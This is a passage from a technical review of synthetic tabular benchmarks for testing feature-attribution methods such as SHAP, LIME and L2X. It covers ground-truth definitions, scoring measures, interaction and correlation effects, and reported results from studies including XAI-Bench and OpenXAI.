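If the outcome is a class, the tester has to turn the formula's value into a label. *Learning to Explain* uses the value as the log odds of one class and draws the label at random with the corresponding probability. With the interaction rule, that class is more likely when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, so neither feature is informative on its own, as with XOR. Barr and colleagues convert the value to a probability and compare it with a threshold to assign the label, so rows with the same feature values always get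 the same label.

A feature can appear in the formula and still have almost no effect. One rule in *Learning to Explain* sets the log odds to

$$-100\sin(2x_1) + 2|x_2| + x_3 + e^{-x_4}$$

and counts all four features as relevant. The sine term is so large that x₁ alone settles the more likely class in about 99% of rows. A model could ignore the other three features and still be very accurate. *Learning to Explain* takes the neural network's error rate as evidence that it had captured the relevant features, but with this formula a low error rate can't show that.

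Barr and colleagues used a formula with a similar problem,

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1^2}{180}\right) - \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{180}\right) + x_1x_2,$$

with both features between −1 and 1. Over that range the cosine stays within 0.0002 of 1 and the sine within 0.02 of 0, so the formula is almost exactly 1 + x₁x₂. A tester therefore has to measure how much each term changes the outcome before listing the relevant features.

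Switch rules test whether an explanation adapts to the row. In the version from *Learning to Explain*, x₁ comes from a normal distribution centred at either 3 or −3, with equal probability. If the centre is 3, the outcome depends on x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + x₅² − 4. If it is −3, the outcome depends on x₆ to x₉ through the formula with the large sine term. No row uses x₁₀. The paper contradicts this rule by listing x₂ to x₅ as the relevant features when the centre is −3, so a tester who copied that list would mark correct explanations wrong.

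The switch feature should have its own score. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) measured how often methods selected the switch on three related datasets. On one of them, L2X found 78.5% of the relevant features overall but selected the switch only 24.3% of the time. A user would see most of the features in the active formula but usually not the one that determined which formula applied.

### XAI-Bench from features to scores

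In their synthetic experiments, Liu and colleagues train a linear regression, a decision tree or a neural network on 1,000 rows and test the explanation methods on 100 others. The features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair. After applying the outcome formula, the software rescales the outcome to mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting the average then gives a mean squared error of 1 for any formula, so errors are comparable across tables.

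Most of the library's formulas add up functions of single features, so they contain no interactions. The exception is a piecewise linear rule. With five features, the weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when the features add up to more than zero, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 otherwise. A feature with a weight of 0 can still affect the output, because changing it may reverse the weights.

The library uses the trained model's Shapley values as the correct answer instead of the formula's weights, so its ground truth is model-level. Calculating these values requires the expected prediction v(S) for every subset S of known features. For conditional Shapley values, this requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. In a real table, few or no other rows may match an applicant on age, income and debt, so an analyst can only approximate that distribution.

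With normal features, there is an exact formula. Let K be the known features and U the unknown ones, and split the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ accordingly. Given the known values x_K, the unknown features are again normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu^* = \mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}.$$

The expression for μ* is the best linear prediction of the unknown features from the known ones, and its error is uncorrelated with the known features. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated also means independent, so the error has the same distribution whatever the known values are. The error's covariance, Σ*, is the original covariance of the unknown features minus the part that the known features explain. Liu and colleagues print a plus sign instead of the minus, which must be a mistake, since knowing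 some features would then make the others more uncertain.

For example, if three features have ρ = 0.5 and only x₂ = 1 is known, x₁ has mean 0.5 and variance 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If x₃ = 2 is also known, the mean of x₁ becomes (1 + 2)/3 = 1 and its variance falls to 2/3. To estimate v(S), the software draws values for the unknown features from this distribution, passes the completed rows to the model and averages the predictions. A linear model needs no draws, because its average prediction is its prediction at μ*. For a neural network, the distribution is exact, but the average has a small sampling error.

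The same formula also works for other generators. In a mixture, the known values change the probability that the row belongs to each group, and the formula then applies within each group. With a Gaussian copula, the tester can convert the known values to the normal scale, apply the formula there and convert the results back to the original units.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. A table with D features has 2^D feature subsets, and the Shapley formula for even one feature uses all of them, half with the feature and half without it. The other features reuse the same values, so explaining one row takes about 2^D expectations, which is 32 for 5 features, 2,048 for 11 and over a million for 20. If each expectation averages 1,000 draws, one row with 20 features takes about a billion predictions. Tests with exact Shapley values therefore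 tend to use tables with few features, unless the model is simple enough to allow a shortcut.

The tester also chooses the explanation methods' settings, which can affect the results as much as the data do. L2X selects a fixed number of features, k, and gives no finer scores. To compare it with SHAP, Liu and colleagues ran it for every k and added up the selections. They also trained it on only 1,000 rows, compared with a million for the original version, and reported that it often failed. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about how L2X performs with enough data.

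SHAP takes values for absent features from reference rows. When Barr and colleagues raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.5, the SHAP values shrank. They then kept the model trained on correlated data but gave SHAP uncorrelated reference rows. The values looked essentially the same as in the uncorrelated test, so most of the change had come from the reference rows.

Liu and colleagues scored each method by the correlation between its attributions and the true Shapley values. They repeated each experiment ten times and included a method that returns random numbers, to show what a useless explanation would score. They also computed four measures that don't require true attributions, including ROAR and infidelity. The methods' ranking depended on the measure. In one test, the method with the lowest correlation with the true Shapley values had the best score on another measure.

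XAI-Bench can also imitate a real table. Liu and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of a set of white wines with 11 chemical measurements, then drew artificial wines from a normal distribution with that matrix. They labelled each one with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a wine's quality from the most similar real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the artificial features differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, and the quality ratings by 0.23. Liu and colleagues considered this a good fit, but the measure compares one column at a time and could miss unusual combinations of measurements. The labelling model has no simple formula that shows which features are relevant, but the tester can still compute the Shapley values of any model trained on the artificial wines.

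### From one ranking to an answer for every row

Tests of this kind are older than SHAP and LIME. In 2011, Cortez and Embrechts, in *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, wrote two formulas with three features each. One was

$$y = 0.7\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1}{2000}\right) + 0.3\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{2000}\right),$$

and in the other x₁ and x₂ multiplied each other's effects. In both, x₁ had most of the influence, about 70%, and x₃ had none. They trained neural networks on 1,000 rows and checked whether their method ranked x₁ above x₂ and gave x₃ exactly zero. The method varies the inputs and measures how much the prediction changes.

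Varying one feature at a time, with the others held at their averages, gave the right ranking only when the outcome was a number. Varying all three features together also worked for most tests where the outcome was a class. In *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining* (2013), Cortez and Embrechts expanded the test to ten synthetic tasks and four types of model.

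Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, gave every row its own answer instead of using one ranking for the whole table. Their smallest table describes loan applicants by job status, credit score and debt ratio, each with four levels. They removed 10 of the 64 possible combinations as unrealistic. For applicants with a job, the formula is

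$$8(x_1-2)^2 + 3x_2^3 - x_3^4 + 4,$$

and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 32. Two larger tables, with 504,000 and 2.6 million rows, use equations for the energy that households spend on travel.

Amiri and colleagues computed the correct explanation for a row by applying the last steps of LIME to the generated data. They selected the most similar rows, fitted LIME's regression with LIME's own settings, and treated the coefficients as ground truth. The test can therefore detect whether LIME's artificial rows differ from those in the generated data in a way that affects the explanation, but not a flaw in the regression, because the ground truth would have the same flaw.

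This ground truth also changed with the settings. On the loan data, LIME's average closeness to it was 0.60 when the regressions used 5 similar rows, 0.47 with 25, and 0.41 with 50. Amiri and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not actually better with 5 rows. The 5-row regressions had too little data and returned many true coefficients of zero, including 27 out of 54 for one feature. LIME's coefficients were usually nonzero, but they tended to be closer to zero than to the nonzero true coefficients in the other tests.

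Two years later, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tried to create data on which an accurate model would have to use the intended features. Their synthetic table has 5,000 rows and 20 features. The generator draws rows from well-separated normal clusters, with independent features within each cluster. For each cluster, it also draws a list of ones and zeros that marks the relevant features, and a weight for each feature. The outcome depends only on the marked features and their weights, and the list is the ground truth for every row in the cluster. They state a theorem that any accurate model trained on this data will follow the ground truth.

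Features that are independent within each cluster can still be dependent across the whole table. Suppose one cluster is centred at (0, 0) and another at (10, 10). Either feature is then enough to identify a row's cluster. An accurate model has to distinguish the clusters to apply the right weights, and it may do so using a feature that the list marks as irrelevant. The model's slope for that feature would be close to zero, because a small change doesn't move the row to another cluster. The feature's Shapley value could still be large, because SHAP may replace its value with one from the other cluster. Whether the model's attributions match the list could therefore depend on the definition of attribution.

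Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025) grades its tables by difficulty. Moustafa divides 10,000 rows with 48 features into groups and labels each group with one of 12 rules, which range from a straight line to interleaved half-circles. The software records which rule and features produced each label. Moustafa generated about 4,000 tables from different combinations of rules, trained a model on each, and kept 11 that ranged from the worst model performance to the best. Moustafa also tested the scoring by adding errors to correct answers and checking that the score fell as the errors increased. *Learning to Explain* and *OpenXAI* already had ground truth for individual rows, although the paper presents its benchmarks as the first tabular ones to have it.

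Image benchmarks developed alongside tabular ones, and some borrowed from them. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks and proposes the name Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground truth (SAIG) for the whole family. It classifies benchmarks by seven features, four of which also make sense for tables; the type of object, its position and the background apply only to images.

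| Feature | Categories in the review | Equivalent for a table |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ground truth | identity, a priori, intervention | a relevant feature, chosen weights, or the effect of removing a feature |
| Values of ground truth | binary, relative, multivalue | a list of relevant features, a ranking, or a number for each feature |
| Generalisability | generalisable or not | whether users can build the test from their own data |
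| Evaluation measure | spatial alignment, statistical agreement, distribution-based, comparative | overlap with the relevant features, correlation, distance between distributions, or comparison of two models or inputs |

The review classifies 12 of the 16 benchmarks as having binary ground truth, and all 12 score explanations by their overlap with the relevant region. Such a test can show whether a method finds the right region, but not whether it gives each part the right amount of credit. The best explanation method also differed between benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to differences in design, task and data, and note that most benchmarks were proposed without an analysis of earlier ones.

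### Four scores for one explanation

Suppose the model is f(x) = 20x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, the table also contains a noise feature x₅, and all five features are independent with mean 0. On a row where every feature equals 1, the true Shapley values are φ = (20, 3, 2, 1, 0). Suppose explanation A gives w = (20, 0, 1, 2, 3). It gets the largest attribution exactly right but ranks the other four features in reverse order.

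**Pearson correlation**, which XAI-Bench uses to compare attributions with true Shapley values, measures how close the two sets of numbers are to a straight-line relationship:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)(\phi_i-\bar\phi)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2\,\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2}}$$

Here w̄ and φ̄ are the averages, both 5.2. The result for A is 268.8/278.8, or 0.96. The large value for x₁ makes up most of both sums, so the errors in the other features barely lower the score.

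**Spearman correlation** replaces the values with their ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. The differences for A are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3 in size, so the score is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

**Top-k precision** is the share of the explanation's k highest-ranked features that are also in the true top k. *OpenXAI* calls this feature agreement. The true top three are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and A's top three are x₁, x₅ and x₄, so A scores 1/3.

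The **share of attribution on noise features** is the total size of their attributions divided by the total for all features. Lower is better, and A's share is 3/26, or 12%. Several of the image benchmarks in the 2026 review measure the complement, the share of attribution inside the relevant region.

A second invented explanation, B, gives (9, 8, 7, 6, 5). It ranks the features correctly but makes them look almost equally important.

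| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman | Top-3 precision | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (20, 0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.33 | 12% |
| B: (9, 8, 7, 6, 5) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 14% |

A is better on Pearson correlation and noise share, and B is better on the other two. A would be more useful for understanding why this prediction is so high, and B for picking three features for a smaller model.

Top-k precision also depends on the number of features. With five features, any two sets of three share at least one member, so A's 1/3 is the lowest possible score. A random ranking averages 0.6 with five features but only 0.15 with 20. A precision of 0.5 is therefore worse than a random ranking when there are five features and far better when there are 20.

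*Learning to Explain* also reports the median rank of the relevant features, which can fail to reflect a serious error. If a method ranks four relevant features first to fourth, the median is 2.5. If it ranks them first, second, third and last out of ten, the median is still 2.5.

Rankings also depend on how the tester treats negative attributions. In the credit example, the Shapley values were 4 for missed payments, −3 for open loans and 0 for years in the job. Open loans rank second by absolute value but last by signed value, behind years in the job, which had no effect on the prediction.

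No score can correct for a mismatch between the definition of ground truth and the quantity a method computes. Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations of a logistic regression trained on HELOC, a real dataset of home-equity credit applications. Plain gradients had a Spearman correlation of 1.000 with the ground truth, and SHAP had 0.291. Gradients would get a perfect score if the ground truth was the model's coefficients, because a logistic regression's gradients are proportional to its coefficients on every row. Even exact SHAP values would usually rank the features differently from the gradients, as they did in the credit example.

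## How accurate are explanations of models trained on synthetic data?

Explanations are usually accurate when the outcome is a weighted sum of a few features, and they get much worse when features interact. Correlation between features also lowers most scores, though part of that drop comes from how testers measure accuracy. Each comparison uses its own data, models and definition of ground truth, so a score of 0.7 in one can be a better result than 0.8 in another.

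### Boolean rules

In *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, Tritscher and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on networks that had learned Boolean rules perfectly, each from 4,096 rows with 12 features. Many of the methods failed on XOR, according to the researchers' summary, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (University of Würzburg, 2020). Most did better on AND and OR, since a weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce either rule, but their explanations quickly became less accurate as these formulas grew more complex.

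Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with new networks and the default settings of Captum, a library of explanation methods. They counted an explanation as correct only if its top-ranked features were exactly the relevant ones.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | Two XORs joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLift | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Shapley sampling | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
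| Plain gradient | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Input-times-gradient | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| Kernel SHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline row and passes the differences back to the inputs. B-ReX, the researchers' own method, masks groups of features and searches for the smallest groups that affect the output.

Kernel SHAP failed on all four rules. On XOR, it picked the correct two of the 12 features 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. The Shapley value itself is probably not the cause, because Shapley sampling estimates the same quantity from random feature orders and did far better.

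Exact Shapley values would score perfectly on XOR. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both true, so the output is 0, and absent features take their values from the whole table. The expected output is ½ when neither x₁ nor x₂ is known, ½ when one is known, and 0 when both are. x₁ and x₂ then each get ½(½ − ½) + ½(0 − ½) = −¼, and the ten noise features get 0.

An estimate can easily miss this. If the software compares the row with a single all-false row, adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets no credit. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also attribute the poor results to the sensitivity of Shapley estimates to sampling when a feature can either raise or lower the output.

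Gradient methods have a different problem with Boolean data. The 4,096 rows determine the network's output at every combination of true and false, but a gradient measures how the output changes between those combinations. Two networks with perfect accuracy can therefore have different gradients on the same row.

Longer formulas lowered accuracy further. On a chain that alternates AND and OR, Shapley sampling was right on 70% of rows with three features and 49% with ten. On a chain that alternates XOR and AND, its accuracy fell from 40% to 15%. An exact match becomes harder with more relevant features, even if the error rate for each feature stays the same, but the decline also appeared on a graded measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. On random formulas that could include XOR and NOT, the divergence rose from 0.139 with three features to 0.269 with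 ten for Shapley sampling, and from 0.071 to 0.105 for Integrated Gradients. B-ReX had the lowest divergence with ten features, 0.072, but it estimates the same degree of responsibility that was used as the ground truth.

### Three tasks with 20 features

Katakam's *AGOP-IxG*, from May 2026, tests explanation methods on tables that each have 5,000 rows, 20 numerical features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the outcome is the class with the highest score after random noise is added.

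| Task | Scores of the three classes | Noise features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | three different weighted sums of x₀ to x₄ | 15 |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin(x₀) + x₁²; x₂x₃ + x₄; cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² | 15 |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂; x₃x₄ + x₅; x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ | 14 |

The true attribution is the absolute value of input times slope, calculated from the formula for the row's class and rescaled to add up to 1. Because it describes the data rather than the neural network, Katakam scored only the rows the network classified correctly, 84% to 92% of the test rows.

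Katakam also proposes one of the five methods in the comparison. AGOP-IxG adds a filter to input-times-gradient:

1. It computes the gradient g of the predicted class's score on every training row and averages the outer products, which gives the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

2. It keeps the directions in which gradients are large across the table and drops those with an eigenvalue below 1% of the largest.
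3. To explain a row, it multiplies the row's gradient by the filtered matrix, then multiplies each entry by the feature's distance from its average.

The filter shrinks slopes that are small across the whole table, as the slopes of noise features usually are. Each cell below gives the Spearman correlation, the top-k precision and the share of attribution on noise features, averaged over four runs.

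| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.895 / 6.6% | 0.516 / 0.514 / 24.4% | 0.534 / 0.521 / 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.801 / 16.0% | 0.511 / 0.515 / 40.9% | 0.466 / 0.478 / 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.915 / 17.2% | 0.358 / 0.423 / 61.9% | 0.230 / 0.367 / 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.685 / 24.5% | 0.403 / 0.441 / 45.3% | 0.432 / 0.463 / 52.6% |
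| Input-times-gradient | 0.521 / 0.643 / 29.9% | 0.400 / 0.440 / 46.1% | 0.431 / 0.467 / 53.6% |

LIME had the best top-k precision on the linear task but came last on the other two tasks. Its Spearman correlation fell from 0.696 on the linear task to 0.230 on the interaction task, where it put 63% of its attribution on noise features. Spreading the attribution evenly over all 20 features would put 70% on noise features.

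Most of the Spearman scores look low partly because of ties. In the linear task, the truth gives all 15 noise features exactly zero. An explanation that ranks everything correctly but gives those features small, unequal amounts gets only

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{15^3 - 15}{20^3 - 20}} \approx 0.76.$$

By that standard, 0.707 is close to the best possible score. In the interaction task, only the three or four features in the winning class's score have nonzero ground-truth values, so the highest possible score is about 0.62 for two of the classes and 0.70 for the third. This lower limit explains only a little of the drop in LIME's score. Top-k precision has a similar problem in this task, because k is six and features tied at zero fill the remaining places in the true top six.

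The network may also compute something different from the formula. A classifier only has to learn the differences between the class scores, so the slope of its winning score can differ from the slope in the formula. The network fitted every training label, including those that random noise had changed, so it may actually use some noise features.

None of the three measures directly tests whether the sizes of the attributions are right, and AGOP-IxG can distort them. Suppose the slopes of two features vary independently around zero, with average squared values of 4 and 1. On a row where the slopes are 2 and 1, the filter turns them into 8 and 1. The ranking is still correct, but the first feature looks eight times as influential per unit as the second, instead of twice as influential. This distortion also tends to lower the noise share.

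AGOP-IxG's advantage did not carry over to real data. Katakam ran ROAR on two tables, Adult Income and Credit Card Default, and measured the area under the accuracy curve as features were removed, where lower is better. AGOP-IxG came last on Adult Income with 0.4005, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.3940, and third on Credit Card Default. The gaps between all five methods were below 0.01 on each table, so ROAR barely distinguished them. Katakam attributes AGOP-IxG's results to its being meant for individual rows, while ROAR used attributions averaged over the table. AGOP-IxG had a clearer advantage in speed, taking at most a tenth of a second per test set, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

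### Why interactions cause errors

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as ways to approximate the model near a row with a simpler function. Interactions between features are hard to capture because the simpler function usually has one term per feature. The effect on each type of method is easiest to see with f = x₁x₂, where the features are independent and have mean zero.

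At its default kernel width, LIME's linear fit gives substantial weight even to distant rows. If the fit covers the whole table, the best linear model of x₁x₂ is flat, because raising x₁ increases the prediction when x₂ is positive and decreases it by the same amount when x₂ is negative. LIME then assigns almost no importance to either feature, and noise features can outrank them by chance.

When a model outputs the product x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is x₂ and the slope for x₂ is x₁. Input-times-gradient therefore gives each feature x₁x₂, and the attributions add up to twice the prediction. Shapley values give each feature half of x₁x₂, so they add up to the prediction. With either method, a user who sees two equal attributions can't tell whether the features interact or contribute separately.

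Summary curves can fail to show the interaction at all. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat for the same reason as LIME's fit. Averaging Shapley values over all rows with the same x₁ also produces a flat curve, because the positive and negative values cancel.

Selbæk and Hammer turned this loss into a test in September 2026. They read each feature's effect from its curve, added the effects up, and checked how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on new rows. Their synthetic outcome combines a sum of single-feature effects, A, with a sum of products, H:

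$$f = \kappa\left(\sqrt{1-\tau}\,A + \sqrt{\tau}\,H\right), \qquad H = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + 0.8\,x_5x_6.$$

A and H both have variance 1, and κ sets the scale of f. When features are independent, H averages zero at any fixed value of a single feature, so A and H are uncorrelated and H contributes a share τ of the variance of f. At τ = 0.5, no set of single-feature curves can account for more than half of that variance. Selbæk and Hammer proved that partial dependence curves reach this limit when features are independent. Estimating the curves more accurately therefore can't recover an interaction, and the explanation needs terms for pairs of features.

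Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested methods that do score pairs. One of them, k-SII, extends Shapley values by averaging the quantity

f(both present) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

over different sets of other features. This is zero if the two features act separately. Oh used eight features, 3,000 training rows and seven formulas with interactions, including products, XOR and a product that applies only when another feature is above 0.5. The score was the share of the true interacting pairs among an explanation's highest-ranked pairs. On the true formulas, k-SII scored 1.000. On trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks it scored between 0.943 and 0.948, so most of the information about interactions was still recoverable from the trained models.

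Friedman's H-statistic, an older method, was much less reliable. It measures how much of two features' joint partial dependence is left unexplained by their single-feature curves. It found every pair of features that truly interacted in the random forests, but its score fell to 0.54 on the boosted trees and 0.15 on the neural networks.

Pair scores still don't show how two features interact. When both inputs to x₁ OR x₂ are true, either one would have been enough. When only x₁ is true in x₁ AND x₂, x₂ blocks the effect of x₁. With fair, independent inputs, the pair score is −¼ in both cases: 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ for OR and 0 − ½ − 0 + ¼ for AND. Oh therefore labels each feature by comparing its effect alone, its effect alongside the row's other values, and the effect of those other values without it. On trained models, these labels were right 86% to 88% of the time. Labels based only on the sign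 and size of k-SII scores were right about half the time and never distinguished the two cases.

### XAI-Bench and correlated features

The main evidence on correlation comes from XAI-Bench (Liu and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome was a sum of nonlinear functions, each of a single feature. The model was a neural network, and its own conditional Shapley values served as the ground truth for the explanations. Liu and colleagues also tested a decision tree on their simulated wine data.

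| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Correlation with true Shapley values, wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.945 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.825 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.745 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.685 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.004 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | −0.108 |
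| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | −0.064 |

SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, while ordinary SHAP assumes that features are independent, so SHAPR's lead partly reflects its closer match to how the ground truth was defined. MAPLE selects similar rows and relevant features, then fits a local model. SHAPR, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE ranked in the same order on the simulated wines, even though the model and data were different. But SHAPR had the lowest ROAR score on the wines, 0.549, while random numbers scored 0.698.

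breakDown came last on the Shapley measure and first on monotonicity. It adds features one at a time, starting with those that have the greatest effect on the prediction, and credits each with the change at its step. Monotonicity also adds features one at a time, in order of their attributions, and compares the sizes of successive changes. Liu and colleagues attribute breakDown's first place to this similarity.

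The lead was small, however. breakDown scored 0.562 and random numbers 0.525, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 over ten trials. On the simulated wines, breakDown came last on monotonicity as well. The paper's text describes monotonicity as counting how often a feature's change is larger than the next one's, but the printed formula counts the opposite.

breakDown follows a single order of features, while Shapley values average over all orders, but this difference can't fully explain why breakDown came last. In an additive model, a feature changes the expected prediction by the same amount wherever it comes in the order, provided that absent features keep their usual distribution. breakDown would then return interventional Shapley values and should score about as well as SHAP. If the network learned something close to the additive formula, breakDown's score below that of random numbers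 suggests a fault in the software or in how the benchmark processed its output.

Liu and colleagues then varied the correlation between features and measured faithfulness. To do this, they redrew each feature's value from its distribution given all the other features, recorded how much the average prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the attributions. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the correlation between features rose, and LIME's score fell by up to about 90% at a correlation of 0.99. MAPLE stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data, though it did much worse on a decision tree than on other models.

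Part of this fall comes from the measure. With five features and a correlation of 0.99, the other four predict a feature to within about 0.11 standard deviations. Redrawing the feature therefore hardly changes its value, and the model's output barely changes even if the model relies heavily on that feature. The measure compares the attributions with these small changes in output, which depend mostly on how far each feature's value happens to be from the value the other four predict.

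Correlation also causes real errors because LIME, interventional SHAP and partial dependence all use unrealistic rows. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, their values in a real row typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, but by about 1.4 if the software draws them independently. The training data have little influence on the model's predictions that far from any real row.

Gradient methods evaluate the model at or near the original row but have a related problem. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ make nearly the same predictions on realistic rows. Their slopes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), so the explanation depends on which model training happened to produce.

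SHAP can still do well on correlated data when the test is how well explanations reconstruct a model's predictions. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence with independent features, as their theorem predicts, but better on 13 real tables with dependent features. To turn SHAP values into a curve, they averaged the attributions over real rows with similar values of the feature, so the curve can include effects of correlated features that partial dependence removes. This makes the curve better for reconstructing predictions on ordinary rows, but accurate reconstruction does not show that SHAP gave each feature the right credit.

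Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional values for tree models by default, and discussing conditional values when the correlation is a meaningful part of the data, for example when one column is a function of another.

### XAI-Bench again in 2026

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, reused XAI-Bench and got very different results. A mesomorphic network produces a separate set of linear weights for each row and uses them to make the prediction:

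$$\hat y = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

The weights, meant as a built-in explanation, can be misleading even when the prediction is accurate. If the true formula is x₁ + 3x₂, the outcome for the row (2, 4) is 14. The weights (1, 3) give 14, but so do (7, 0), which leave out the effect of x₂.

A trained network can also predict accurately while its weights for a row are far from the true slopes. Hammer and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 rows generated from 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. Its mean squared error was 0.0115, close to the minimum of 0.01 set by the noise. But on one test row, its weights were −0.005 and 0.009, while the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905. When the researchers added a training penalty that makes each row's weights predict the network's output at nearby points, the weights became 0.656 and 0.913.

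The XAI-Bench experiment compared LIME and SHAP, both applied to TabResNet (a neural network for tabular data), with mesomorphic networks built on the same design. The table shows how well each method's explanations correlate with the true Shapley values.

| Outcome | Random | LIME | SHAP | Mesomorphic | Mesomorphic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
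| Nonlinear additive | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Piecewise constant | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

On the nonlinear additive data, SHAP scored 0.09, compared with 0.810 in the 2021 experiment. The change of network probably can't explain such a large gap, because XAI-Bench calculates the ground truth from whichever network is being explained. The scoring may have changed too. Random numbers averaged 0.58 for faithfulness on the linear data, whereas Liu and colleagues reported almost zero, and some of the ROAR faithfulness scores exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Although they share a name, the two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

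The new method did much better on scaled infidelity, the average squared error of the explanation's slopes, which Hammer and colleagues introduced for the study. On the piecewise constant data, the network with the penalty had an error of 0.13, compared with 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. But the penalty trains the weights to behave as local slopes, while SHAP values are contributions, so SHAP values could be exactly correct and still score badly.

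### Results that recur across studies

LIME and SHAP both did well on linear outcomes in XAI-Bench, in Katakam's tests and in the mesomorphic-network study. Their ranking was less consistent on other outcomes. SHAP was more accurate in the 2021 XAI-Bench results and on both of Katakam's nonlinear tasks, but LIME was more accurate on the piecewise constant data in 2026. Those data contain sharp steps but no interactions, so nonlinearity alone does not necessarily make LIME fail.

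New methods also tend to rank first in the tests in the papers that introduce them. B-ReX, AGOP-IxG and the penalised mesomorphic network each ranked first on most or all of the main scores in their own studies, and each study's ground truth or main measure was close to what the new method calculates. Oh is an exception, because its method for finding interacting pairs scored 0.86 to 0.91 on trained models, below k-SII. Oh presents its labels, rather than this method, as its contribution.

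## When an explanation is wrong, is the method or the model at fault?

If an explanation disagrees with the formula that generated the data, either the explanation method or the model may be at fault. The method has access only to the trained model, which may have learned something other than the formula. Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. It arises whenever a tester scores an explanation of a trained model against the data's ground truth.

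### An accurate model with the wrong weights

Suppose the outcome is y = 2x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A trained model has learned f(x) = x₁ + x₂. Its error on any row is x₁ − x₂, so its mean squared error is

$$E[(x_1 - x_2)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.99 = 0.02.$$

The outcome has a variance of 4, so the model accounts for 99.5% of it. On the row (1, 1), the model and the formula both give 2, but the interventional Shapley values are (1, 1) for the model and (2, 0) for the formula. A method that describes this model perfectly will have an error of 1 on each feature if the tester takes the formula's values as ground truth.

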